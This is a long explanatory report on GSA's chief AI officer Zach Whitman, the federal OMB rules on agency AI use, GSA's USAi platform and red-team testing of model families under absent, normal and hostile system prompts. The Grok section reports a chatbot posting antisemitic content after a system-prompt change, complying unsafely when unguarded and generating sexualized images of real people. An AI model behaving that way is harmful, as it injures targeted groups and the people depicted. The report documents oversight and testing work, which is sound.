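# Zach Whitman on balancing the speed of federal AI adoption with risk controls

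## Whitman's job and the federal rules on AI use

Zach Whitman is the chief data scientist and chief AI officer of the General Services Administration (GSA), the US agency that buys goods, buildings and technology for the rest of the federal government. A chief AI officer promotes the use of AI in an agency and manages its risks, and Whitman has done that job under both President Biden and President Trump. According to Constellation Research's short biography, *Zach Whitman*, he studied geology at Colgate University as an undergraduate, and the University of Canterbury awarded him a doctorate in hazard and disaster management. In *Power of AI* (2024), an episode of GSA's podcast, Whitman said the field covers what an earthquake does to the communities it hits and how they can prepare, and that it involved a lot of geospatial statistics and forecasting. He then joined a small analytics practice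 at the consulting firm Deloitte that moved from one federal agency to the next. The projects were short, and he regretted rarely seeing how they turned out.

Whitman has said he joined the government because he had seen communities go without certain investments when nobody had enough data to make a good prediction, and much of that data could only come from public agencies. He spent seven years at the Census Bureau working on how it publishes its data, then moved to GSA as chief data scientist in July 2023. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported his appointment as chief AI officer that November, shortly after Biden's executive order on AI required agencies to create the post. GSA's *About the community*, a web page last updated on 1 June 2026, still lists him as chief AI officer, but it does not establish whether he held the post in December 2026. Whitman has always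 spoken as a serving official, so his statements show how GSA's AI chief explained the agency's course, not necessarily what he privately believes.

### Why GSA's choices reach other agencies

GSA's decisions about AI reach further than most agencies' because other agencies buy through it. Its OneGov program negotiates governmentwide deals with technology vendors, and its USAi platform lets agencies try AI models. According to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*, an agency tests models on USAi, picks one, and then gets access to it through OneGov at a near-zero price. GSA also writes contract terms, and Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the agency had just issued a long-awaited clause for AI purchases.

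GSA also affects other agencies' use of AI through security approval. A federal IT system needs a formal security approval, called an authorization to operate, before it goes into use. GSA runs FedRAMP, which authorizes cloud services for use across agencies so that each agency doesn't have to start its own security review from scratch. Many agencies therefore have to wait if FedRAMP is slow to review AI products, and many may inherit any flaw it misses.

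At an industry event, Whitman called GSA "an enabler for the federal workforce", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA Positions Itself as a Federal AI ‘Enabler,’ CAIO Says*. In the 2024 podcast, he stressed that GSA's AI expertise extends well beyond the chief AI officer's function, and he credited the agency's buying arm with its guidance on procuring generative AI.

### An officer with two duties

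The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memos bind federal agencies, sets the rules that define Whitman's job. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) calls such memos "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures an agency can act on. Whitman first worked under OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21.

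M-24-10 gave the officer ten duties on coordination, four on promoting innovation and seven on managing risk. The same person had to remove barriers to AI, advocate for it inside the agency and in public, and make sure the agency used no AI that broke the rules. M-25-21 has a shorter list, which opens with promoting "responsible AI innovation and adoption". Most of the risk work is in a single item on what the memo calls high-impact AI.

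Under both memos, the chief AI officer alone may waive a required safeguard for an AI application. The official whose job is to promote AI adoption therefore also decides when to waive a safeguard. As checks on this power, the agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and a governance board oversees AI in each large agency. An official at deputy-secretary level chairs the board and the chief AI officer is vice-chair, but neither memo gives the board an explicit veto over waivers.

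### M-24-10: safeguards for rights and safety

OMB issued M-24-10 on 28 March 2024. The stated aim was to advance AI governance and innovation while managing AI's risks, above all those to the public's rights and safety. The memo's strictest rules covered two categories:

- **Rights-impacting AI** has an output that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services.
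- **Safety-impacting AI** has an output that produces an action, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, with the potential to significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

Under each heading, OMB also listed 14 groups of uses that it presumed belonged there, from controlling electrical grids to screening job applicants. Only the chief AI officer could remove a listed use, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB.

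Agencies had to apply nine minimum practices to AI in both categories. Before using the AI, an agency had to complete an impact assessment, test the system under realistic conditions and obtain an evaluation from someone outside the development team. It then had to monitor the system, review it at least once a year, respond to new risks, train the operators, provide human oversight of consequential decisions and publish a plain-language description. If the impact assessment found that the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the risks", the agency was not supposed to use the AI.

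Agencies had to follow six more practices for rights-impacting AI. They had to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, reduce harmful ones, and keep monitoring for discrimination after launch. They had to consult affected communities and notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. Where practicable, they also had to offer human reconsideration and a way to opt out of the AI in favor of a human.

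A waiver is a written decision to excuse one particular application of AI in an agency's work from one or more minimum practices. The chief AI officer could grant one only after a risk assessment specific to that system, and only if the officer found that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall or would seriously impede critical agency operations. Agencies had to certify their waivers every year and publish a summary of each, as far as law and policy allowed. OMB could separately grant one extension of up to a year.

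Two public documents let outsiders follow some of this. One is the compliance plan, in which an agency explains how it will carry out the memo. Plans were due within 180 days, by 24 September 2024, and then every two years until 2036. The other is the AI use-case inventory, a list of an agency's AI uses that is updated every year. From 2024, agencies had to identify which entries were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to file individual inventories.

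The strictest deadline was 1 December 2024. From that day, an agency had to follow the minimum practices or stop using the AI, unless it had an extension or a waiver. OMB told agencies to enforce this, where possible, through existing checkpoints such as the authorization to operate.

### M-25-21: one category and a faster pace

That deadline had passed about four months before OMB replaced the memo. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order at the start of his second term, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under it. Trump signed another order on 23 January 2025 that began a review of those inherited policies, and OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April.

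The new aim was to accelerate federal use of AI, and OMB told agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach". In the statement that accompanied the memo, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on bureaucracy and outdated procurement (White House, 2025). The memo still bars agencies from speeding up adoption to the public's detriment and requires them to stop using high-impact AI whose risks they cannot properly mitigate.

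A single category, high-impact AI, replaced the earlier two. The central test is still whether the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. That effect may be on civil rights or privacy, access to programs and government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The definition no longer lists the environment separately. OMB's new list of uses presumed to be high-impact has 15 entries and omits several earlier ones, including emotion detection, online student monitoring and tenant screening. These uses can still count as high-impact if they meet the general definition.

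M-25-21 also sets a higher bar for the presumption to apply. Under M-24-10, it covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. Under M-25-21, the AI must serve as a principal basis for the decision. The new memo also makes it easier to take a listed use out of the category. An "appropriate agency official" can now do so by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and the officer has to send OMB the determination only on request. M-24-10 required a report within 30 days. The agency must still publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as law and policy allow, and the chief AI officer may overrule the official at any time.

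OMB cut the minimum practices to seven: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route to appeal, and feedback from users and the public. It made some of that reduction by merging practices. The independent evaluation, for instance, is now a review inside the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must now sign for it. OMB also removed the instruction to reject AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

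The waiver test in M-25-21 is almost word for word the same as in M-24-10. M-25-21 adds an exemption for pilots of limited scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify these pilots, and the agency must track them centrally. Participants should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the minimum practices apply where practicable. OMB had encouraged pilots in M-24-10 as a last stage of testing, with strong safeguards, but gave them no general exemption.

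Agencies again had 180 days to complete their compliance plans. They had the same time for their AI strategies, for which M-24-10 had allowed a year. Both were due on 30 September 2025, the date on GSA's strategy. Agencies had 270 days to write a policy on generative AI and 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices for high-impact uses. The annual inventory was still required, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires an individual entry for every high-impact use.

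M-25-21 was still the governing memo in mid-2026. The Federation of American Scientists treated it as current guidance in an analysis that year, and in July GSA still described its plans on its website as a response to the memo. Neither source shows whether the memo was still in force in December 2026.

| Matter | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that needs safeguards | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact | Merged |
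| Minimum practices | Nine for both categories, six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven for all high-impact AI | Merged and cut |
| Waiver | Chief AI officer only, after a written risk assessment | Same | Kept |
| Inventory | Annual and public | Annual and public | Kept |
| Discrimination | Tests across groups, mitigation and continued monitoring | No separate practice; impact assessment and monitoring cover unlawful discrimination | Merged and weakened |
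| Notice to affected people | Agency tells people when AI leads to an adverse decision | No such minimum practice | Dropped |
| Appeal | Human reconsideration for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Human review and appeal for all high-impact AI, when appropriate | Kept and extended |
| Opting out | Human alternative, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped as a general rule |

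Brookings stresses continuity between the administrations, while the Federation of American Scientists finds similar elements in a more flexible model that gives each agency more discretion. Continuity fairly describes the agencies' internal governance, which kept the officer, the board, the inventory and the waiver. It is a less accurate description of the safeguards for people affected by a decision, who kept the option to appeal but lost two protections that M-24-10 had spelled out.

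### Two tools under both memos

Suppose a benefits agency installs a tool that reads each claim and recommends approving or refusing it, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The agency also gives its staff a chatbot that summarizes meeting notes.

Under M-24-10, the claims tool was presumed to be rights-impacting, even with a caseworker involved, because it significantly influenced who received a critical government benefit. Before launch, the agency had to compare the tool's accuracy across demographic groups and check whether harmless-looking data, such as a postal code, stood in for race. If it could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the tool for decisions, as far as the law allowed. The agency had to notify claimants it turned down because of the tool and give them a contact and, where applicable, information on how to appeal. Claimants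 could also ask for a human to handle their claim without the tool, where practicable.

M-25-21 also lists the adjudication of benefit claims, so whether the minimum practices apply depends largely on how heavily the caseworker relies on the AI's recommendation. If it is a principal basis for the decision, all seven practices apply and the claimant can seek human review. If an official concludes and documents that it is only one input among many, the practices do not apply unless the chief AI officer disagrees. Even when the practices apply, they do not require the agency to tell the claimant that AI was used, and a claimant who does not know about the tool can hardly argue that it was wrong. Other laws, which M-25-21 leaves in place, may require notice of the refusal itself.

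The meeting-notes chatbot falls outside the special categories in both memos because nobody's benefit or safety depends on its output. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), the GSA strategy that names Whitman as its preparer, puts summarizing meeting notes in a tier of "low-risk, high-value" services. Ordinary security and privacy rules still apply to the chatbot. If staff began using the same chatbot to summarize claimants' hearings and an adjudicator decided cases from the summaries, the agency would have a new use case to review, quite possibly a high-impact one.

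## 2023 to January 2025: asking whether AI should be used

### From a default block to a directive

GSA had rules for chatbots before OMB issued either memo and before Whitman joined the agency. On 9 June 2023, David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, signed letter CIO IL-23-01, which set a temporary policy on large language models, the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the letter, GSA warned that staff might enter federal data into a platform not authorized to hold it, and that the company behind the tool might train its model on that data, which the model could later reveal to other people.

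The agency therefore blocked public AI tools on its network and devices by default. Employees could get an exception for research related to their jobs, or for non-sensitive uses that involved only public data or general questions. They first had to describe their planned use in a form. Nobody could enter nonpublic information, including personal data, internal emails and drafts. Anyone who used a model to write code or material for publication had to check the output by hand.

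GSA chose not to publish the letter at the time, but Federal News Network obtained a copy. The outlet also reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had told its staff a month earlier that it was blocking ChatGPT and similar sites while it studied the risks. GSA's block had exceptions for research and public data, which left staff some room to experiment.

Shive later described how the policy came about in FedScoop's *With generative AI, GSA encouraged its workforce to ‘explore this space’* (2024). He said GSA first let its staff explore the tools and watched what they did over its network. Some tried test sites or worked with public data, which Shive considered fine. Others tried to connect the tools to private internal datasets, and "we needed to cut everything off". His team then reopened access through a request form and a light approval process. Shive said the risky behavior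 stopped, though he gave no figures.

The letter was due to expire on 30 June 2024, according to *GSA issues interim rule for controlled access to generative AI* (Cooper, 2023). GSA replaced it on 7 June with directive 2185.1A, which covered how the agency assesses, buys, uses and monitors all kinds of AI. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024) explained that the directive let employees use public AI tools for non-sensitive purposes so that they could learn what was on the market. GSA compared this to professional training.

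That permission was a smaller change than the new standing process for reviewing AI in the agency's own work, since the 2023 letter already allowed non-sensitive uses by exception. GSA wrote the directive to carry out M-24-10 but kept it for seven months after OMB replaced that memo, until GSA (2025) issued a new version in November.

### How a proposal moved through review

The September 2024 compliance plan, which names no author, divides AI oversight between two bodies. The AI Governance Board consisted of executives and set the agency's tolerance for risk. The deputy administrator chaired it, with Whitman as co-chair. Whitman also chaired the AI Safety Team, a more technical group with someone from every board member's office. The team reviewed each use of AI and made recommendations, which the board ruled on.

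Besides technology officials, the board included the chief financial officer, the general counsel, the head of the civil rights office and deputies from the services that run GSA's purchasing and its buildings. The copy of the plan on GSA's website in January 2025 also lists the chief diversity and inclusion officer. A later copy omits that post but is still dated September 2024.

An office that wanted a tool to read IT help requests and send each one to the right team, for example, would submit the idea to the AI Safety Team. In the October 2024 episode of GSA's podcast, Whitman called this a "grassroots effort" that gave staff somewhere to propose workflows that AI could improve.

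Whitman would then assign a member of the team as the proposal's steward, who had to summarize it in their own words and present it to the other members. GSA doesn't explain this rule in the plan, but an obvious benefit is that at least one reviewer has to understand the idea well enough to explain it without relying on the applicant's or the vendor's description.

The team then reviewed the tool's risks, looking for privacy problems, biased algorithms, security weaknesses and unintended consequences. It also had to consult the people who would use the tool and judge whether it would work, suit GSA's existing systems and comply with the law. Finally, the team considered the data involved, the intended outcome and the potential for harm to decide whether the tool met M-24-10's definition of rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI. A tool that sorts help requests would not meet it, so the team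 could approve or reject the tool and record its reasons.

For a tool that matches faces to verify people's identities, the team would send a recommendation to the board, which made the final decision. The project's staff would have to keep records of risk assessments, real-world tests and data audits in a central repository that both bodies could consult. If GSA found after launch that the system broke the rules, the board and the chief information officer's staff would order it shut down. Staff would then cut off access and secure or destroy the data, and an incident team would review what had gone wrong.

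The plan is somewhat inconsistent about the limits of the team's authority. In one passage, the board confirms that "all AI systems" meet GSA's standards before deployment, while in others it decides only on AI that affects rights or safety. The second reading fits better with Whitman's account in the podcast, in which the team ruled on use cases as they came in and the board handled strategy, priorities and risk tolerance.

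### How GSA looked for AI that nobody had reported

Reviewers can only assess AI they know about. For its public inventory, GSA asked every office each year to list all its current and planned AI, however small, on a standard template. Offices also had to report changes, such as a new AI feature in an old system or a retired tool. Whitman was responsible for the list's completeness and oversaw periodic audits of it.

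Because an office could forget an entry or not recognize a product as AI, GSA also planned to use checks it already ran for other reasons. A new system needed an authorization to operate, staff had to request new software, and officials reviewed IT purchases under a 2014 law, the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act. At each of these points, someone in the chief information officer's organization could notice AI that the office had not reported. This method adds little work and is hard to avoid for a new system. It is probably weaker when a vendor adds an AI feature to software GSA has already approved, because the update may not trigger a new request.

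The 16 December 2024 version of GSA's *AI use case inventory* (2025) has 23 entries. Six had reached the stage GSA calls "implementation and assessment", ten were at earlier stages and seven had been retired. Only one, the face matching in the government's sign-in service Login.gov, was labelled "rights-impacting", and none was labelled "safety-impacting".

Around the middle of the year, Robin Carnahan, then head of GSA, had counted about 150 pilot projects using 132 tools, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Carnahan explains GSA's path to AI adoption*. The list is short by comparison, but it may not have missed anything, because a pilot is not the same as a use case and many pilots may have ended by December. GSA did not explain the difference.

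GSA's accounts of its help-request tool also don't match. In a June 2024 blog post, the agency wrote that AI "is being used" to route IT tickets that staff had previously sorted by hand. According to the December inventory, GSA was still building its model for that job and staff were still routing the tickets manually. Unless the post referred to a different tool, either the post was premature or the inventory was out of date.

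### Whitman's test: "should it do the thing"

In the podcast, Whitman explained the thinking behind the two bodies. He described a group that had chained several AI tools together so that smart glasses could identify a stranger by their face, search the web for more information about them and show it to the wearer. Each part was technically possible, but for Whitman the example raised an "editing question" about whether people want such a thing. He thought the question was especially important in government, which has a responsibility to use AI openly and in a way that people can trust.

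Whitman said GSA wanted its review board to ask of a tool "should it do the thing", rather than rule on whether it could. The board therefore included lawyers, ethics officials, finance staff and people from the business lines. On this view, engineers alone might miss an objection that a lawyer or a building manager would see at once.

An entry in the 2024 inventory shows how this question differs from the formal one in M-24-10. GSA staff had trained a model to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, so that an automated script could use Amazon's cloud console without being blocked. GSA labeled the project neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, which seems correct. But whether a federal agency should build software to get past a vendor's bot check is the kind of question Whitman wanted reviewers to ask. The inventory lists the project as "initiated" and does not record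 whether anyone raised that question.

Whitman said that using AI tools was becoming a norm in industry and that GSA had an obligation to give its employees access to them, partly for the sake of their careers. He also expected the public's habits to change. GSA had held a hackathon on how federal websites should work if people began taking their questions to ChatGPT first, and Whitman compared the possible shift to the arrival of Google, when organizations redesigned their sites to suit its algorithm.

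Whitman was more cautious about what AI could do on its own. He said some people talked as if the tools could run whole processes "hands off the wheel", and "we're not in that space". In October 2024 he saw their value in helping people get started, work faster and shed routine tasks. Staff therefore needed training, and each workflow needed a decision about where a human would check the output. The two parts of his view are fairly consistent, because if a person remains in charge of the work, the agency can hand out general tools widely and save its closest scrutiny for uses that affect the public.

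The arrangement depends on employees checking what the AI produces, and GSA soon had some evidence of how they do this. In October 2024 it gave about 250 employees access to Google's Gemini for 90 days, for work with public, non-sensitive information. Halfway through, evaluators interviewed 10 of the 13 most frequent users for GSA's *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence users needs*. Gemini worked best on small, concrete tasks, such as helping with code or summarizing one part of a document. The users knew that it could be wrong and said that a human should review its output, but they checked it in different ways, and a few suggested clearer rules and guardrails. Ten heavy users cannot represent a whole agency, though they had more practice than almost anyone else in the pilot.

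### Equity and speed in the blog posts

"GSA focuses on transparent, equitable AI", an unsigned GSA post from June 2024, urges agencies to keep assessing how AI affects equity, fairness and accessibility, and invites the public to comment. Whitman's quotes in it are mostly about other things. He recalled that GSA had adopted email and the internet early without knowing exactly how they would help, and he hoped AI would free staff from "repetitive and mundane tasks". His view on equity appears only in one paraphrased sentence, which says GSA was working to ensure that technology is used appropriately and in support of equity and accessibility. He went into more detail in the podcast, where he praised GSA's study of whether face-matching software performs differently across demographic groups.

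In a January 2025 post, GSA quoted Whitman on both public trust and speed. He was proud of an approach to data that "fosters public trust", and said the agency had started from the ground up to ensure it had "vast and equitable data". He also said GSA's goal had always been to "decrease the time to experiment" and reduce organizational overhead so that staff could test ideas quickly. He made this case for speed more than two months before OMB told agencies to accelerate AI adoption.

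### What the plan left open

The compliance plan is weakest on waivers of safeguards. GSA had no waiver criteria of its own and relied on the test in M-24-10, but it required an office to submit its waiver request, with a risk assessment, to the governance board. The plan provides for reporting a waiver to OMB "if the board and CAIO approves", which suggests that Whitman, as chief AI officer, needed the board's agreement. M-24-10 did not explicitly require that check. But the same passage also says that the chief AI officer may waive a practice "in coordination with" other officials, which is looser.

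GSA had issued no waivers when it published the plan. This is weak evidence that the agency was strict, because the minimum practices did not become binding until 1 December 2024 and clearly applied to only one entry in that month's inventory.

GSA's monitoring of AI was also unfinished. The agency tracked how AI systems interacted with its network and had automated alerts for violations of its rules. These measures can reveal an unapproved connection, like the ones Shive described, but not a wrong or biased answer from an approved tool, which looks like ordinary traffic. GSA acknowledged that it was still developing a strategy for monitoring how AI systems behave and perform, and still evaluating tools for continuously monitoring generative AI.

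The plan also sets no time limit for reviewing a proposal and does not report how many proposals the team had approved or rejected, so outsiders could not tell how long staff waited for a decision or how often the team decided that AI should not be used.

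## 2025 and 2026: wider access to AI and tests before approval

At an industry event in Reston, Virginia, Whitman said that the new administration's priorities promoted speed, while safety, transparency and the ethical use of AI remained themes under both presidents. GovCIO Media & Research dates the event only to a Tuesday, but it probably took place between March 2025, when GSA launched its internal chatbot, GSAi, and August 2025, when it opened a platform for other agencies. Whitman spoke of the chatbot as already in use and the platform as work in progress.

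OMB's memos support Whitman's account on speed and, for the most part, on safety. They support it less on transparency, because M-25-21 dropped the requirement to notify people affected by AI decisions.

Whitman made nearly the same case for access as in 2024, again calling AI tools a norm and saying GSA had to do right by its employees. But he now talked less about whether a tool should exist and more about how well each model did the work of a particular office, such as procurement. GSA was also asking whether a model introduced biases or gave bad legal advice.

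In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a national strategy that covers the government's own use of AI. GSA summarized its priorities as smarter infrastructure, streamlined adoption and coordinated federal action. The plan also calls for procurement guidelines that limit the government's language model contracts to developers "who ensure their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias", as quoted in FedScoop's *Advocacy groups urge OMB to bar Grok from federal government*. An executive order issued with the plan told agencies to buy only models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Agencies therefore had to adopt AI faster while also assessing the models' likely outputs.

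### One platform for many agencies

GSA opened GSAi to its staff after its AI Safety Team evaluated several major vendors, according to FedScoop's *GSA is planning to bring its chatbot to the rest of government*. Employees could use models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GSAi also had an API, which lets an agency's own software send requests to the models, and a console for monitoring safety and performance. That summer Stephen Ehikian, GSA's deputy administrator, said nearly half the agency's employees used GSAi every day.

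In August 2025 GSA offered other agencies their own version, called USAi, for free. Each agency works in an isolated environment, and GSA maintains the infrastructure. The first models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and GSA added Amazon and Microsoft within about three months. In the September 2025 strategy that Whitman prepared, USAi's general chatbot is in the first of three tiers of use, which is meant for broad access and "cultural adoption".

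Whitman's first argument for sharing was that agencies were wasting effort. "Everyone's building the exact same thing," he told reporters in July, after comparing GSA's design with another agency's. He hoped a common platform would make some separate AI contracts unnecessary.

He also wanted agencies to be able to switch models. In Reston, he said that locking in with a single vendor made no sense when the field moved so fast and the uses were so varied. At an event in August, he said that new models that might outperform others came out every week, according to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025).

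That autumn, Whitman also argued that agencies had long relied on the market to tell them how to use such tools, whereas USAi gave them "practical, hands-on data". FedScoop's *GSA AI chief says USAi has become like ‘code development’ between agencies* also quotes Shive, GSA's chief information officer, as saying that users rate the answers they get, and that GSA analyzes the ratings over time to rank the companies' models and see which suits each kind of question. The ratings are probably more useful for comparing clarity and convenience than accuracy, because someone who doesn't notice a mistake may give a wrong answer a high score.

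Whitman conceded that a shared service had "drawbacks". An agency doesn't fully control the platform or its choice of models. GSA builds for general purposes, so it may never prioritize a specialized model that only one office needs. USAi can therefore free an agency from dependence on one AI company but make it depend on GSA's priorities. Whitman answered in August 2025 that GSA did not want to provide this service for long and expected the market to take over.

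### How GSA tests a family of models

Before GSA puts a model on its platform, it tests the model's "family", meaning related versions from the same company. Whitman explained the method in an interview, apparently on 31 July 2025, for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA staff red-team the models, deliberately attacking them to find out how they fail. They measure performance as well as harm, partly to learn whether a product does what its maker advertised to agencies.

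The harm tests depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user types a question. GSA runs each model in three ways:

1. **With no system prompt**, to see how the model behaves by default.
2. **With a normal system prompt**, to see how it behaves under instructions like those an agency might set.
3. **With a hostile system prompt**, to see how easily bad instructions can push it into harmful behavior.

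A model might refuse to write an insult about a religious group under the normal prompt but write one when it has no prompt. An agency could use that model safely only by keeping the prompt in place. A model that refuses in all three runs better protects the agency against a careless or malicious administrator.

GSA staff then take the results to what Whitman called the "safety board", apparently the AI Safety Team, and ask whether the model family meets the board's standards. Whitman did not say in the published interview what score a model needs to pass. GSA's spokespeople did not answer FedScoop's question about whether the agency was also testing for misinformation.

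Testing by family saves work, but a new version can behave differently from an old one. Behavior can also change when a company rewrites the system prompt without changing the model. Whitman said GSA runs commercial models from the large cloud providers inside its own infrastructure. This gives GSA some protection, because a change to the system prompt of a company's public chatbot should not automatically reach GSA's copy. An agency that buys the company's own chatbot may not have that protection.

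### Grok: on sale but not on the platform

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Someone had apparently added an instruction to its system prompt not to "shy away" from certain claims. xAI later removed the instruction and apologized.

Days after the posts, FedScoop reported that GSA coders were discussing adding Grok to a testing sandbox. xAI then announced "Grok for Government" and said every federal agency could buy its products through GSA. House Democrats wrote to GSA for more information. They were concerned that the work would boost Musk's businesses and asked whether it was consistent with cybersecurity programs such as FedRAMP.

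Asked about Grok, Whitman said GSA was interested from a "measurement perspective". The agency wanted to measure every major commercial model, he said, and "we're not trying to put it into operation". He acknowledged that GSA could put Grok into use later but declined to speculate. His answer covered GSA's own platform but not the sales channel, where xAI was already advertising to agencies.

GSA left Grok out when it launched USAi in August. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a Wired report that GSA had also dropped a planned deal with xAI after Grok's antisemitic posts. A GSA spokesperson said the agency was moving "quickly, but deliberately" and that a model's absence was not a final decision.

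Later that month, more than 30 advocacy groups, led by Public Citizen and Color of Change, asked OMB to bar Grok from the government. They argued that its record violated the administration's own rule that models be truth-seeking and neutral. Axios reported that they also cited OMB's instruction that agencies stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly mitigate. These arguments were strong because they relied on standards the administration had already accepted. The groups also went much further, writing that the government should trust no large language model until Congress passed robust legislation. That would have ruled out Grok's competitors too, regardless of their test results.

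The White House, however, apparently wanted GSA to offer Grok again. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes an email, published by Wired, in which Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's buying arm, wrote that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". The schedule is GSA's catalog of contracts from which agencies can order. The email is evidence of political pressure over what GSA sold, but it does not show that anyone changed a test result.

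In September 2025, GSA announced a OneGov deal that offered Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 per agency until March 2027. xAI promised to provide engineers to help agencies install the models, and agencies could upgrade to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP's security standards.

A GSA official defended the decision in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official said the AI Safety Team and GSA data scientists had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported outputs, tested for systemic bias and looked for the cause of the failures. They gave the results to the chief data officer's office, which concluded that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. In July, however, Whitman had said the safety board would judge the results. The official's account also doesn't mention testing Grok 4 Fast, which was part of the deal.

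Even then, GSA kept Grok off USAi because the agency had not finished its internal safety tests, according to a summary of Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*. In October the advocacy groups wrote to OMB again. Around the turn of the year, Grok generated many sexualized images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it had made about three million in a few days, including tens of thousands depicting children.

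The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*, published on 27 February 2026, gives the fullest newspaper account of GSA's own findings. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that a GSA team had sent top officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The team had found that these went beyond rare cases to "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". GSA officials had recently been told to put xAI's logo on USAi, but Grok itself was still not available there, largely because of safety concerns.

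Gruenbaum told the newspaper that GSA had followed its established procedures and would "keep it on schedule", apparently referring to the contract catalog. In March, after reports that the Pentagon would let xAI into classified systems, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defense secretary asking for a summary of the concerns GSA had raised and how the Pentagon had dealt with them (Warren, 2026).

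It is unclear how the dispute ended. In April 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) listed xAI among the companies whose models USAi offered. GSA may have approved Grok for the platform after February, or the list may be based only on the logo. In September, Musk reposted a claim that Grok was helping to power America.gov, the government's new AI website. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) repeats the claim but cites only that post.

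### What the test controls

GSA's test decides which models the agency puts on its own platform, USAi. From September 2025 until at least February 2026, the test did not stop other agencies from buying a model that GSA had kept off USAi. The buying agency still had to get an authorization to operate and apply M-25-21's safeguards to any high-impact use itself.

In *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, J.B. Branch (2026) argues that the cheap OneGov deal made adoption possible before oversight was complete. Branch works for Public Citizen, which had campaigned against Grok for months, but the article cites a specific case. The Energy Department was piloting Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to answer questions, summarize material and draft documents, while the department's own inventory listed pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as still in progress. This is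 worrying at a laboratory that works on nuclear weapons safety, though it does not prove a breach. The pilot exemption in M-25-21 may apply, and Branch does not say whether the laboratory got Grok through OneGov.

GSA replied that it had reviewed Grok rigorously, had followed its procedures and was continuously monitoring the model, but it did not explain why a model fit for sale was unfit for a sandbox. Grok 4 may have met the guidelines only with suitable standing instructions, which would fit the finding about "unguarded configurations". GSA had written suggested prompts for agencies that told a chatbot to stay neutral, factual and nonpartisan. But if Grok's safety depended on such instructions, the buyer had to know that and keep them in place.

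Whitman presented OneGov as useful for "experimentation purposes on low-risk use cases", as quoted in a summary of Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says*. In May 2026 he said agencies on USAi could use GSA's evaluations to check that a model was safe and fit for their purpose. On this view, agencies consult the test results but choose the model themselves. This division of work is reasonable if every buyer can see the results, but only 15 agencies were using USAi in April 2026.

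### Enrollment, value and fees in 2026

USAi grew more slowly than its launch had suggested. GSA announced in August 2025 that the platform was available to all federal agencies, but it had a waiting list the following April. On 11 June 2026, Deputy Administrator Michael Lynch said more than 25 agencies were using it. MeriTalk (2026) reported that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, while *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) gives the figure as 16 and credits MeriTalk. One of the figures may be an error, since "sixteen" and "sixty" sound alike.

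In February 2026, Whitman promised to publish results from USAi. He planned a public report on its first six months and a steering committee of participating agencies. "We owe the public some transparency" about what USAi was doing and whether it was succeeding, he said in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). GSA would draw on data about which agencies used the tools, what they used them for, how many people used them and how the tools affected their missions. The material an agency put into the tools would stay private to that agency. Later coverage of USAi's fees in MeriTalk and FedScoop does not mention a published report.

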